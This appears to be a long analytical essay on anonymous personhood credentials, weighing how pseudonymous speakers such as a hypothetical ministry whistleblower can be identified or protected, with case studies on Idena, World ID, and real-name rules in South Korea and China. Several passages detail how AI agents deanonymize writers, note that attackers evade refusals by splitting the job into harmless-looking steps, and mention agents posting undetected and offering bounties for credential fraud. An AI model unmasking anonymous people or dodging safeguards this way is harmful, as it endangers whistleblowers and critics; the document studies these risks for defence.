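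Bits of identifying information add up when the facts are independent. An American's full date of birth provides nearly 15 bits, home ZIP code about 15, and sex one, for a total of about 31. Singling out one of 330 million Americans takes only about 28. But people are not spread evenly across ages and ZIP codes, so the three facts are not enough to identify everyone. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a study of AI agents that put names to anonymous interviews, gives the classic estimate that they single out about 87% of Americans.

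Knowing that the speaker is "an employee of this 500-person ministry" provides 24 bits of identifying information and leaves only 9 to find, because 2⁹ is 512. Nine yes-or-no facts that each split the staff in half would provide those 9 bits. Real posts can identify someone with fewer facts, since some facts are true of far fewer than half the staff. The numbers in this table are invented, but nothing in it is unusual for a whistleblower's posts.

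| What a reader has learned | People who fit | Bits used | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 billion | 0 | 33 |
| She works at the ministry | 500 | 24 | 9 |
| She works in procurement | 40 | 27.6 | 5.3 |
| She has seen the file on one tender | 8 | 30 | 3 |
| She was away in the first week of March | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| She joined before the current minister | 1 | 33 | 0 |

The ministry can go further down this table than her readers can, because it has the leave records and the logs of who opened which file. She may therefore be well hidden from the public but easier for her employer to identify. The credential adds little to this risk. Her lasting pseudonym matters more because it ties all these clues to one person.

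### Proving a job without giving a name

The minister's defenders may say the speaker is an outsider who makes things up. If the ministry gives its staff digital cards and signs each one, she could use her phone to prove in zero knowledge that she holds a valid card, without revealing which one. That would confirm the second row of the table, which readers would otherwise have to take on trust.

The speaker can choose how large a group to name in her proof. If she proves only that she works for a government with 200,000 employees, an observer needs nearly 18 more bits of information to identify her. Naming her ministry, which has 500 employees, reduces that to about 9 bits, and naming the procurement office reduces it to about 5. Only people who could have made the proof count toward the size of the group, so if 30 of the ministry's 500 employees have put the card on their phones, she is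 one of 30.

Renewing the proof makes her slightly easier to identify. If she proves every month for two years that she still works there, anybody who joined or left in that time drops off the list of suspects. If 15% of the staff leave each year, about 361 of the original 500 remain. She loses about half a bit of anonymity, which is small compared with what one careless remark about a holiday would reveal.

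A newspaper could also confirm that a speaker works in government without identifying her or using cryptography. A reporter looks at her staff card and tells readers only that the source works in government. The newspaper can describe her as vaguely as it likes, and it can check the figures she provides, which a zero-knowledge proof about her job cannot do. Her safety then depends on the reporter's silence and on what a court or a thief could find in the newspaper's records.

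### Recognising people by what they write

Until recently, working through clues like these took an investigator hours, and few pseudonymous writers were worth the trouble. Language models have made it cheap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

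The attacker's recall, the share of all targets correctly identified, was 67%. Precision, the share of the attacker's answers that were right, was 90%. At that precision, one accusation in ten names the wrong person, but a ministry that only wants to frighten its staff may accept that error rate.

Lermen and colleagues then ran larger tests against fixed lists of accounts. Models summarised each account, shortlisted the most similar ones, picked the best match and gave it a confidence score. An attacker can require a higher score, which raises precision and lowers recall.

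| Task | Accounts to search | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| Match one person's comments in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's later comments to their earlier ones | 10,000 | 68% | About a third |

An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, reached 0.1% on the first task. In the film test, identification depended heavily on how much people had revealed. The models were given only opinions about films and, at 90% precision, identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

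These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful writer. The people in the first test had published the link themselves, so they may never have tried to hide. The other two tests split one account in half, but a person who runs two accounts usually behaves differently on each. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall, but they see no reason why the attack should make more wrong guesses about people outside the tests.

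A proof of employment would help such an attacker in two ways. The first is that it shrinks the list. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision was 55% with 89,000 accounts to search, 68% with 1,000 and 82% with 100. A 500-person ministry would presumably fall between the last two, if its staff had revealed as much about themselves as the people in the test. The second is that it guarantees the writer is on the list. Let π be the share of searches in which a true match exists. Let T be the share of those that the attacker gets right, W the share it gets wrong, and F the share of hopeless searches in which it names somebody anyway. Then

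precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

If T is 50% and W and F are both 5%, precision is 91% when a match always exists. It falls to 9% when a match exists in only one search in a hundred, so most accusations are false. An attacker can compensate by answering only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their attack would still find about 9% of people at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. A proof of employment guarantees that a match exists, so π is 1.

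### What later studies found

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests exactly, but other researchers have run similar attacks. The AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews about work after removing the participants' names. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. They then wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on people who had held public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, so that they knew the right answers. The best models named the person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. People who seek publicity are much easier to find, so the 3.4% is probably the better guide to the average employee, although it leaves out correct guesses that nobody could verify.

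The newest models can sometimes identify an author without a web search or a list of suspects. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Adding the conference's published list of reviewers to the prompt raised the figure from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. A staff directory might similarly help a ministry identify an employee who writes anonymously.

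The model also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. It recognised 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. When it gave a confidence of 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. Desai and colleagues think recognition depends mainly on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, and they found that a model's rating of how well it knows someone predicts whether it will recognise their work. The model named none of the conference reviewers it rated as unknown.

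That is fairly good news for the civil servant if she has published nothing under her own name. A model might connect her posts to her pseudonym, but it has no signed writing from which to learn her style. Her ministry, however, holds years of her memos and emails and could use a model to compare them with the posts. None of these studies used workplace writing, so the success rate is unknown, but a comparison among 40 procurement officers is much easier than a search of the whole internet.

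### Ways to make writing harder to trace

Removing names does little to hide a speaker. When Wen and Li masked the names in interviews that models could identify, at least one model still identified 85% of the sample. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A whistleblower can change a few harmless details, such as the month of a holiday, but changing much more would damage the accuracy that readers value her for.

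Rewriting text to hide who wrote it has a mixed record. Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 then recognised the writers of 10% of the Reddit comments, down from 17%. On a set of peer reviews contributed by volunteers, the success rate of two models fell from about 41% to 15%. Models still recognised most of the famous fiction writers from their subject matter. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) builds a test for such rewriting from 53 real interviews in which an AI agent could identify the speaker or narrow the choice to a few people. The test measures both whether the agent still succeeds and how much useful content survives, because deleting all the text would also prevent identification.

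Letting a model write the whole text may hide an author best. Desai and colleagues found that models could name the author of only 1% to 4% of recent public peer reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written. The civil servant could give a model her notes and post what it writes. Readers would then have more reason to call her a bot, but an anonymous credential is a good answer to that accusation.

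AI companies could also have their models refuse to identify people. Fable 5.2 refused requests on about a quarter of the Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but only about 1% when they sent the same request through the company's API. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can work, because an attacker can divide the job into summaries, searches and rankings that each look harmless. They suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download users' posts. This would slow a search of a million accounts, but it would not slow a ministry reading a single account.

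### Starting again under a new name

A personhood check adds fairly little risk for pseudonymous writers who have published a lot under their own names, because an AI model may be able to identify them from their writing anyway. It adds more risk for people such as the civil servant, whose writing the models cannot match to a name.

A personhood check matters most to someone who has already made a mistake that could identify them. The usual remedy is to abandon the account and open another. The third test in the table imitates this by leaving a year's gap between a user's earlier and later comments, and at 99% precision the attack missed about two-thirds of the users. With a fixed account code, the forum would miss none of them, because it would either refuse the new account or know which old one it replaced. A leak or a court order could then give the ministry that information.

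Designers can restore the fresh start, but with drawbacks. If codes change at fixed intervals, as in Porcelli's ideal version, she can begin again at the next change, but so can everybody the forum has banned. A forum could instead let only members in good standing exchange an old account for a blind-signed token that opens a new one. The forum could not tell which former member had opened the new account, but this hides her only if many people swap accounts at about the same time. She would also lose two years of reputation and have to write about something else or in another style, because readers who remember the old account could recognise her without any software.

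### When someone demands the secret

Anyone who gets the secret number s from a verified speaker's phone can recompute all her account codes. An ordinary search of the phone finds only the apps and logins still on it, but an official with the secret can also find accounts she removed years ago. The official can instantly compute her codes for a list of ten thousand sites and try to sign up with them. If a site refuses a second sign-up, she already has an account there.

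Since 2019, the US government has asked most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. An officer who suspects that an applicant has left one out has no easy way to check. With a one-per-person credential, the officer could ask the applicant to unlock their phone and try to sign up for the site, which would fail if they already had a verified account there. Many US states forbid employers to demand the passwords to workers' personal accounts, but those laws might not cover a request to show a code.

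Other demands go to the platform, such as the Department of Homeland Security's subpoenas for the names of government critics. In January 2026 the department withdrew a demand that Meta identify whoever ran accounts tracking immigration agents in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, after the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it in court. An anonymous credential would help against this kind of demand, because a forum that asks for an account code instead of a phone number has less to hand over. The forum may still hold network addresses and private messages, however.

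The code could also expose her without her phone. Today no employee can prove that they did not write an anonymous post. If the ministry learns the account's code, from a leak or a subpoena, it could ask all 500 employees to compute their own codes for the forum and show that they differ. The 499 others could clear themselves in a minute, and most would have good reason to, so she would stand out by refusing. This test would be less effective with several issuers, because a code from one does not show whether an employee opened the account with another. It would also be less effective if a number of her colleagues refused on principle or had never enrolled.

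To escape both dangers, she would need a system in which she could not prove the link to her account even if she wanted to. She could be given a decoy secret, but it would have the same weakness at sign-up as Ford's fake voting tokens. If the forum rejects the decoy, the decoy doesn't protect her, and if the forum accepts it, she gets a second identity, which breaks the one-per-person rule. Two other designs keep the rule.

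| Design | What someone with her phone can learn | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed secret | All her accounts, past and present | No protection against force |
| Decoy secret that works | The decoy's accounts | Everyone can hold two identities |
| New secret each year, with the old one deleted | Accounts opened this year | Yearly enrolment, and bans that lapse |
| Code used once to obtain a sign-up token | That she took a token at the forum, but not which account it opened | No second chance, and no later check on who holds the account |

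In the last design, her phone shows the forum her code and the usual zero-knowledge proof. The forum confirms that the code is new, marks it as used and blind-signs a random token. Some days later she opens an account with the token, and her phone deletes it. The forum cannot tell which code led to which account. Someone who seizes the phone can find out that she once took a token, but she can say that she never used it, and nothing in the system can disprove this. She must also memorize her forum password, because a saved login would reveal her account.

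Bans still hold under this arrangement, since a banned member's code has already received its only token. But a member who forgets her password, or whom a moderator bans by mistake, cannot get back in. The forum also cannot check, a year later, that the person who opened an account still has it. A member could sell the account to a company that runs AI agents, and the forum would still count it as a verified person.

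## Whether the checks keep machines out

If enough verified members sold or rented their accounts to companies that run AI agents, honest users would bear the risks of the check and the machines would still be there. The best evidence comes from Idena, a network that aimed to give each person one account and kept bots out for almost three years.

### How Idena's members became puppets

Idena launched in August 2019 with one vote and one equal reward per person. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it until May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its currency, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

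Every one to three weeks, all members took a test at the same moment. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and members had to choose the one that told a story. Because the tests were simultaneous, even very quick people managed only two accounts or, rarely, three. No software passed the test in those years.

Buying accounts was also risky. Idena locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a stake, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, which cancelled the account. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, withdraw the stake after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing.

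Operators hired people to take Idena's test instead. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to one address at the same moment, which suggested that software held their keys. Modified versions of Idena's app let people take the test but hid the key from them. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted finding more than 500 people who would take the test for pay. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. The median reward was $14 per round for about 15 minutes' work, while the median wage was about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator could pay well by local standards and still keep most of the money. Images from a group in Egypt showed children taking part.

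Warnings printed on the puzzles did little to stop this. In March 2021, to make the pools visible, Idena began letting members formally assign their accounts to an operator, with one vote for the whole pool. This worked, but it also made pools cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%, and the share that people ran alone fell from 62% to 27%.

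All 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts showed signs that the operator held the members' keys. Payments between pools suggested that 23 operators ran them. By May 2022 those 23 controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards, and the top three alone had 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The operators sold their earnings quickly, which pushed down the currency's price, and members feared that the network would collapse.

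Because Idena gave each pool only one vote, people who ran their own accounts held 89% of the votes. They voted to make rewards rise with the amount of currency an account had locked up, though less than proportionally. One group of pools, which had 1,280 accounts at its peak, disappeared after the change, but Idena had given up its principle of equal rewards.

Some pool members may have joined knowingly and been happy with the deal. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt this was common, because they found no advertising for such a service and almost no complaints about it. The distinction hardly matters for a forum, because one operator would control all the accounts either way.

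People can sell a credential when it is worth more to someone else than to them. Idena created that value by paying for each account. Operators would earn no such income from a forum that doesn't pay its members, so they would need a campaign to hire them. But a forum that checks people only at sign-up would be easier to cheat than Idena, which made every puppet return for each test.

### The price of a thousand voices

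People were selling World's credentials before its currency launched. According to Cryptonewz, the company acknowledged in May 2023 that somebody had paid people to sign up for World IDs that then went to another person's app. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* described buyers in China and sellers in Cambodia and Kenya. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that ZachXBT, who investigates crypto fraud, has since argued that this black market undermines the project's purpose.

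A campaign that wants 1,000 verified accounts can estimate the cost from reported prices. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop that sells Gmail accounts. Global Voices' *'I sold my iris; now what?'* (2025) describes what World itself offered people in São Paulo for an iris scan. At least 400,000 residents accepted the offer in about four months. The last row assumes that the campaign rents people for 12 weeks, gets them through a re-check every two weeks, and pays them what Idena paid.

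| What the campaign buys | Price each | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A phone check for an X account | $0.10 | $100 |
| A Gmail account | $1.37 | $1,370 |
| A World ID on the black market, at the lowest price CryptoSlate reported | $30 | $30,000 |
| A new iris enrolment, at World's São Paulo rate | $105 | $105,000 |
| A rented person, at Idena's rates | $2 to $14 per re-check | $12,000 to $84,000 |

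These figures are rough. The $30 price is an allegation from 2023, and World paid the $105 in its own cryptocurrency. But a strong check seems to make a fake account hundreds of times more expensive than a phone check does. A spammer who earns a few cents per account would lose money at that price, but it would not stop a government, or a lobby with a budget like the $150,000 Chevron gave the Bay Area group.

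The check also makes bans more effective. Suppose a forum bans half of the fake accounts every month and the campaign replaces them. Over a year the campaign needs 6,500 credentials, which cost $195,000 at $30 each but $650 at ten cents each. But a bought World ID can open an account at every service that accepts it, so a campaign active on ten sites pays $3 per account.

Even the buyer may be a machine. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer human workers bounties for tasks that include credential fraud. The median bounty was $25.

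### Re-checks and what they reveal

World's main defence against sold credentials is to check the owner's face again. Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* describes a selfie that the phone compares with the image from enrolment. This makes a World ID much less useful to a stranger, but World acknowledged in its white paper that it cannot fully trust the phone or its camera. The check also doesn't stop owners who are paid to take the selfie themselves.

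Frequent re-checks make renting more expensive. At Idena's lowest rate, a fortnightly check would cost an operator $52 a year per account. It would also give others 26 more chances a year to observe the civil servant. A selfie that never leaves the phone reveals little, but a return visit to an Orb or a fresh proof from an issuer reveals more. Regular renewal would also let a ministry find her by suspending its suspects' credentials.

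Expiry has similar drawbacks, since everyone must enrol again to catch the few who sold their credentials. Revocation is easier on honest people. World planned to let a person return to an Orb, cancel their old World ID and get a new one, though as far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, it had not done so by December 2023. If it did, a seller could cancel the credential after the sale, much as an Idena seller could withdraw the stake, so buyers would pay less. The civil servant could also cancel a credential on a phone the police had taken.

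Porcelli describes two cryptographic deterrents that nobody has added to his tokens. One reveals the owner's identity if a token is used too often in one place. The other makes selling dangerous by letting a buyer steal the seller's secret. Both would also expose honest users if a software bug or a thief triggered them.

### When a person lets an agent post

A verified person may also let an AI agent run the account without selling it. This is generally legal, subject to disclosure rules like those in California and the EU, and some people have good reasons for it. The civil servant could have an agent post at random hours so that her colleagues could not match her posts to her lunch breaks.

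Porcelli's Clear Human Web deliberately allows users to delegate their tokens. A site cannot tell a delegated token from a rented one, so the monthly quota is the only limit on either.

World wants AI agents to declare themselves. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit with which a verified person can delegate a World ID to an agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that the toolkit works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Websites can see when one person has several agents, according to Blockchain News. World argues that sites should set limits per person, because the number of agents can grow indefinitely but the number of people cannot, EconoTimes reported. As an example of what happens to agents without such proof, World cited Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon blocked soon after its launch.

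A forum could forbid agents instead, but a check at sign-up cannot enforce that rule. The Zurich researchers broke such a rule for four months without any user voicing suspicion. A stricter forum could ask the owner to approve each post on their phone. According to Axios, the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a real person approved certain actions.

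Per-post approval would be a light burden for the civil servant, who posts a few times a week, but it would barely slow a campaign. If 1,000 rented people each approved ten posts a day, at ten seconds per post, the work would total about 28 hours a day and cost $20 at the median Indonesian wage.

The word "human" beside an account therefore means something different under each rule.

| The forum's rule | What "human" tells a reader |
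|---|---|
| Agents may post within a person's quota | Somebody's quota covers this account |
| Agents must declare who backs them | A verified person answers for this agent |
| No agents, with a check at sign-up | A person opened the account |
| No agents, with approval of every post | A person pressed a button for this post |

World's labels add to the confusion. Its "Proof of Human" requires an Orb, but its app also offers a "Proof of Presence" that needs only a quick check on the phone. A reader who sees a badge would need to know which of the two the forum accepted.

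Whichever rule applies, readers could conclude from the civil servant's badge only that someone is behind her posts. They could conclude the same from a hostile commenter's badge, though the person behind those posts may have been paid a few dollars.

### Forged credentials

A campaign that could forge credentials would not have to pay anyone. Adler and colleagues assumed that AI could not break strong cryptography. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those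 standards by mid-2027.

Outsiders have used an advisory that the US National Security Agency published three days earlier to try to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which many websites and apps use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considers RSA, the older method that Privacy Pass tokens rely on, a possible stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already recommended the algorithms that Valsorda considers safer.

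If Valsorda is right, the European wallet is vulnerable to fake identities. The main zero-knowledge scheme for it proves that the user holds a document with a valid elliptic-curve signature. Someone who could forge that signature could create documents for people who do not exist, and the proof, which hides real users' names, would also hide the forgery.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Against a weaker version of HAWK, the attack recovers keys and signs chosen messages within hours, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. An attacker who could forge a credential issuer's signatures this way could admit any number of machines. The issuer would not notice, because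 forged tokens never pass through it. A forum would notice only if the forger was careless, for example by submitting more tokens in a month than the issuer had signed.

An attacker who breaks the issuer's key can forge new tokens but still cannot find out who used the old ones. In the earlier example of a blind signature, Alice's token 46 reached the issuer as 28. Suppose Bob's phone sent 52 on the same day. If the attacker finds token 46 at a forum, either of them could have used it, because 46 with a blinding number of 3 gives 52 (27 × 46 is 1,242, which leaves a remainder of 52 when divided by 85). The token can be matched to nearly every other user in the same way, so even unlimited computing power cannot pick out the right one.

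Account codes do not have this absolute protection. Someone who could reverse the hash function could recover Alice's secret from one code and compute all the others. Public discussion does not suggest that the hash functions are weak. But some designs compute the codes with elliptic curves, and breaking that cryptography would expose everything a person had posted under their codes.

Recorded internet traffic is a more immediate danger. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. If a government has recorded the civil servant's connection to the forum and can one day decrypt it, it could read the posts she sent from her home address without needing the token. A forum can limit this danger by switching to post-quantum encryption now, but it cannot protect traffic already recorded.

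Replacing a weak signature stops further forgery, and Porcelli's tokens expire anyway when the issuer changes its key. The forum would still have to find the accounts that forgers had already opened, and the simplest way would be to make every member prove personhood again.

### Issuers that invent people

Any issuer could sign credentials for people who do not exist without breaking any cryptography, because it holds the signing key. Russia, for example, could do this with passports. Under Porcelli's design, an issuer could also sign tokens without checking anybody, and every site that trusted it would admit machines.

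Outsiders can count credentials, but that catches only very large frauds. Suppose 1.2 million people in a country have enrolled and the government adds 50,000 false ones. The total rises by about 4%, which wouldn't look suspicious. On a forum with 10,000 active members, a quarter of the false people would outnumber the real members. An auditor could compare a sample of enrolment records with the passport register, but that wouldn't help if the government controls both. Blind signatures make the fraud harder to trace, because nobody can tell which tokens went to real people.

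The remedy is to stop trusting the issuer. Porcelli proposes a public list of accepted issuers, and an issuer's tokens would stop working once its key was removed. He leaves open who should run the list and how quickly they should act. Each extra issuer gives the civil servant an alternative to her own government, but it also gives someone else the ability to issue credentials for people who don't exist. If the forum drops her government's issuer over false accounts, it also shuts out every honest citizen who has no other credential.

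## Who falls silent or is shut out when speakers must be verified

A compulsory check shuts out honest people even when every issuer is trustworthy, because some cannot pass it and others would rather stay quiet than try. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 2% of the people on a site. A check on every member shuts out more people than that if over 2% of them cannot or will not complete it.

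No country or large forum is known to have made an anonymous credential compulsory for posting, so nobody has measured what share of speakers such a rule would silence or shut out. Most of the evidence comes from places where the authorities could trace speakers, or where readers could see their names or home provinces, so only some of it applies to anonymous credentials.

| Why someone might not post | Would an anonymous credential remove the reason? |
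|---|---|
| The police or a court can look up her name | Yes, if the design works |
| She believes that they can | Only if she trusts the design |
| Readers can see her name or where she lives | Yes, unless the badge itself reveals something |
| Signing up is a nuisance | No |
| She lacks the document, phone or contacts that the check requires | No |

### South Korea's verified commenters

South Korea first required people to verify their identity on election forums in 2005. After several cases in which anonymous users exposed and insulted private individuals, parliament extended the rule, and from July 2007 large websites had to check everyone who posted. According to the Constitutional Court ruling that later struck the system down, a user typically gave a name and a resident registration number, and a credit-rating agency confirmed them. The user could still post under a nickname, but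 the site held a record that made the nickname traceable. The site had to keep that record until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted the post.

The rule covered 35 sites in 2007. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day for every kind of site, and the number rose to 153. Blogs and social networks stayed exempt because the regulator treated them as private.

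### Whether abuse fell

The law's supporters expected people to behave better once they knew they could be traced. Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two political forums before and after July 2007, with the same period of 2006 as a control. One, on a leading portal, allowed nicknames. The other, run by a newspaper, already displayed real names. On the nickname forum, the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after. Over the same dates in 2006, it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. On the real-name forum, the share stayed at about 4.7%.

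It is less clear that individual people changed their behavior. Of 199 nickname users who swore in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in 2006. Cho and Kim report that the least active of these users stopped swearing, while the most active became more likely to swear again. But they compared each group from 2007 with all the 2006 users together. People who post once a month are less likely to swear twice in any year, so this method could produce the same split even if the law had no effect.

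The share of posts containing any of 52 expressions they classed as slanderous also fell. The list included a vulgar nickname for the president. On a political forum, fewer rude words about the president could count as a benefit of the law or as part of its cost.

By April 2012 the government had announced that it would drop the rule, and many sites had already stopped checking. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 26 news sites during a two-week election campaign. They searched 13,219 political comments for swearing and name-calling. On the five sites that still verified people, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the 21 that had stopped.

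The verifying sites had more very active commenters, but the gap remained when Cho and Kwon compared people who wrote similar amounts. However, the sites chose whether to keep verifying users, and those with the most unruly readers may have had the most reason to. The result makes it hard to believe that verification greatly reduced abuse, but it does not show that verification caused abuse.

Of the comments from people who logged in through a social network, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of other comments. Readers could click through from the social-network comments to the commenter's profile. Cho and Kwon infer that people care more about what their peers see than about what the authorities could find out. But people chose how to log in, so the politer ones may simply have preferred the social login.

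*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) found that online commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, by roughly 2% on the study's scale. The gap was wider on controversial petitions and those linked to a scandal. The study analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition, and about a fifth of the comments contained at least one aggressive expression. Everyone gave the site a name and address, then chose whether to display the name, and 29% hid it.

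Rost and colleagues explain this by arguing that a petitioner who thinks a minister has behaved disgracefully gains credibility and support by saying so under a real name, especially among people who have signed the same petition. A commenter on a news site has a more mixed audience. The study cannot establish that showing a name makes anyone more aggressive, because the commenters chose whether to show theirs. It does show that many people will write insults on a site that has their address, but it provides no evidence about people whom nobody could trace, because the site held everyone's details.

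The measure of aggression was broad. It included a comment that called German deportation policy disgusting and inhuman, which is harsh but ordinary political criticism.

### Who stopped posting

Researchers can count insults more easily than posts that people never wrote. On the Korean nickname forum, the number of people posting fell only slightly in the first 60 days under the law, from 1,943 a month to 1,871. The number of posts fell by about 10%, although it had risen over the same dates in 2006. After six months there were more than twice as many posts as before the law, but that period included a presidential election.

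Cho and Kim also checked whether people who had posted in the month before the law came back in the month after. On the nickname forum 31% did, compared with 37% in 2006. On the newspaper's forum, where names had always been visible, the share rose from 43% to 54%. This pattern is consistent with some people leaving because they had become traceable, but two forums are too few to rule out other causes. The study probably also understates the effect, because most large Korean sites already verified identity at sign-up. Existing members had nothing further to do, and anyone the check had put off was never in the data.

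In China, the microblogging service Weibo began requiring users to register their real identities on 16 March 2012, though they could still post under a nickname. In *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) followed 166,725 popular accounts that had posted in the 99 days before the change. In the 99 days after it, 57,155 of them (34.3%) posted nothing. Total posts fell for about a month, but the drop was not statistically significant.

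Some of the third of accounts that went silent may have been abandoned for other reasons, and the study does not report how many go quiet in an ordinary 99 days. The closest thing to a control group is the users who gave their location as Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macau or "other", whom the study treats as outside the rule. The odds of going silent were about twice as high for users in mainland China. Users with fewer followers or without the platform's verified status were also more likely to stop.

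Fu and colleagues then matched 3,000 accounts that went quiet with 3,000 similar ones that did not, and compared what they had written before the rule. The quiet accounts had more often used terms such as "two meetings" (the annual political sessions in Beijing), "Cultural Revolution" and the name of an official at the centre of a scandal. This is consistent with political speakers dropping out, but the quiet accounts had also more often mentioned Valentine's Day, Women's Day and White Day, a romantic holiday on 14 March. Many of the terms, political or not, were topical in the few weeks before the deadline, so the quiet accounts may simply have posted more in those weeks.

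Other events coincided with the deadline. The Communist Party had removed a prominent politician, Bo Xilai, the day before, which probably brought more censorship, and some users may have opened new accounts. Fu and colleagues call their findings preliminary. *Managing the micro-self*, based on 22 interviews with Weibo users and editors in 2012 and 2013, warns against seeing users as either obedient or defiant. It found that the companies did much to mediate between users and the state.

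### When readers do the silencing

On 28 April 2022 Weibo began publicly labelling every post and comment with the writer's province, or country if they were abroad. Yang and Xu, who published *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* in 2025, were already recording comments on 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, to capture them before censors could delete them.

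Officials had justified the labels as a defence against foreign interference, but overseas users did not comment less. On posts about a particular province, though, comments from Chinese users in other provinces fell from 6.1 per post to 0.4, and critical comments became rarer. Local users also commented less at first but soon came back.

Yang and Xu argue that fear of the state does not explain this, since the people who returned were those criticising their own province's officials, who have the most to fear. Replies that insulted people for where they came from rose sharply, almost all of them between users from different provinces. In one exchange, a user from Fujian mentioned "mafia" in the north-east, and others answered with remarks about Fujian's fraudsters. The study covers only the first page of comments under prominent accounts, in the days around the change. Li, Xu and Guo (2026),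 in *Location, Location, Reaction*, studied more than 160,000 Weibo comments and argue that the labels can suppress negative comments or provoke more of them, depending on the setting.

At the end of October 2023, Weibo began requiring users with more than a million followers to display their real names, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023).

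The location labels are the Chinese evidence most relevant to anonymous credentials. Under Porcelli's design, a token reveals which country's issuer signed it. If a forum displayed that country beside each post, an exile writing about politics at home would carry a foreign label that her opponents could easily use as an insult. The forum can avoid this by checking the token and showing only that it was valid. The civil servant would face the same choice if she proved that she worked for the ministry, because the proof that makes her credible would also help hostile readers identify whom to attack.

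### The theft and the court

In July 2011 hackers stole the names, mobile numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of two Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* blamed the real-name law for making the breach worse. That is only partly fair, because large sites had been collecting identity data before the law, but the law did prevent the sites it covered from collecting less.

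The government then said it would scrap the system. The Constitutional Court got there first, on 23 August 2012, with a unanimous ruling for three people who had been unable to comment without verifying themselves and for an online newspaper. It accepted that the state could try to reduce defamation and help victims, but found the rule excessive for these reasons:

- **Other methods were available.** Investigators could trace many offenders through network addresses. Sites could remove or block posts, and courts could punish the authors or award damages. Someone determined to hide could use another person's name and number under the rule anyway.
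- **The benefit was doubtful.** Research submitted by the regulator itself did not show a significant fall in defamatory posts. Users could also move to foreign sites, which the rule could not reach.
- **The burden fell on everyone.** People unsure of what the law forbade would probably give up posting once they had to supply a name and number. The stored records could leak, or the police could use them for other purposes.

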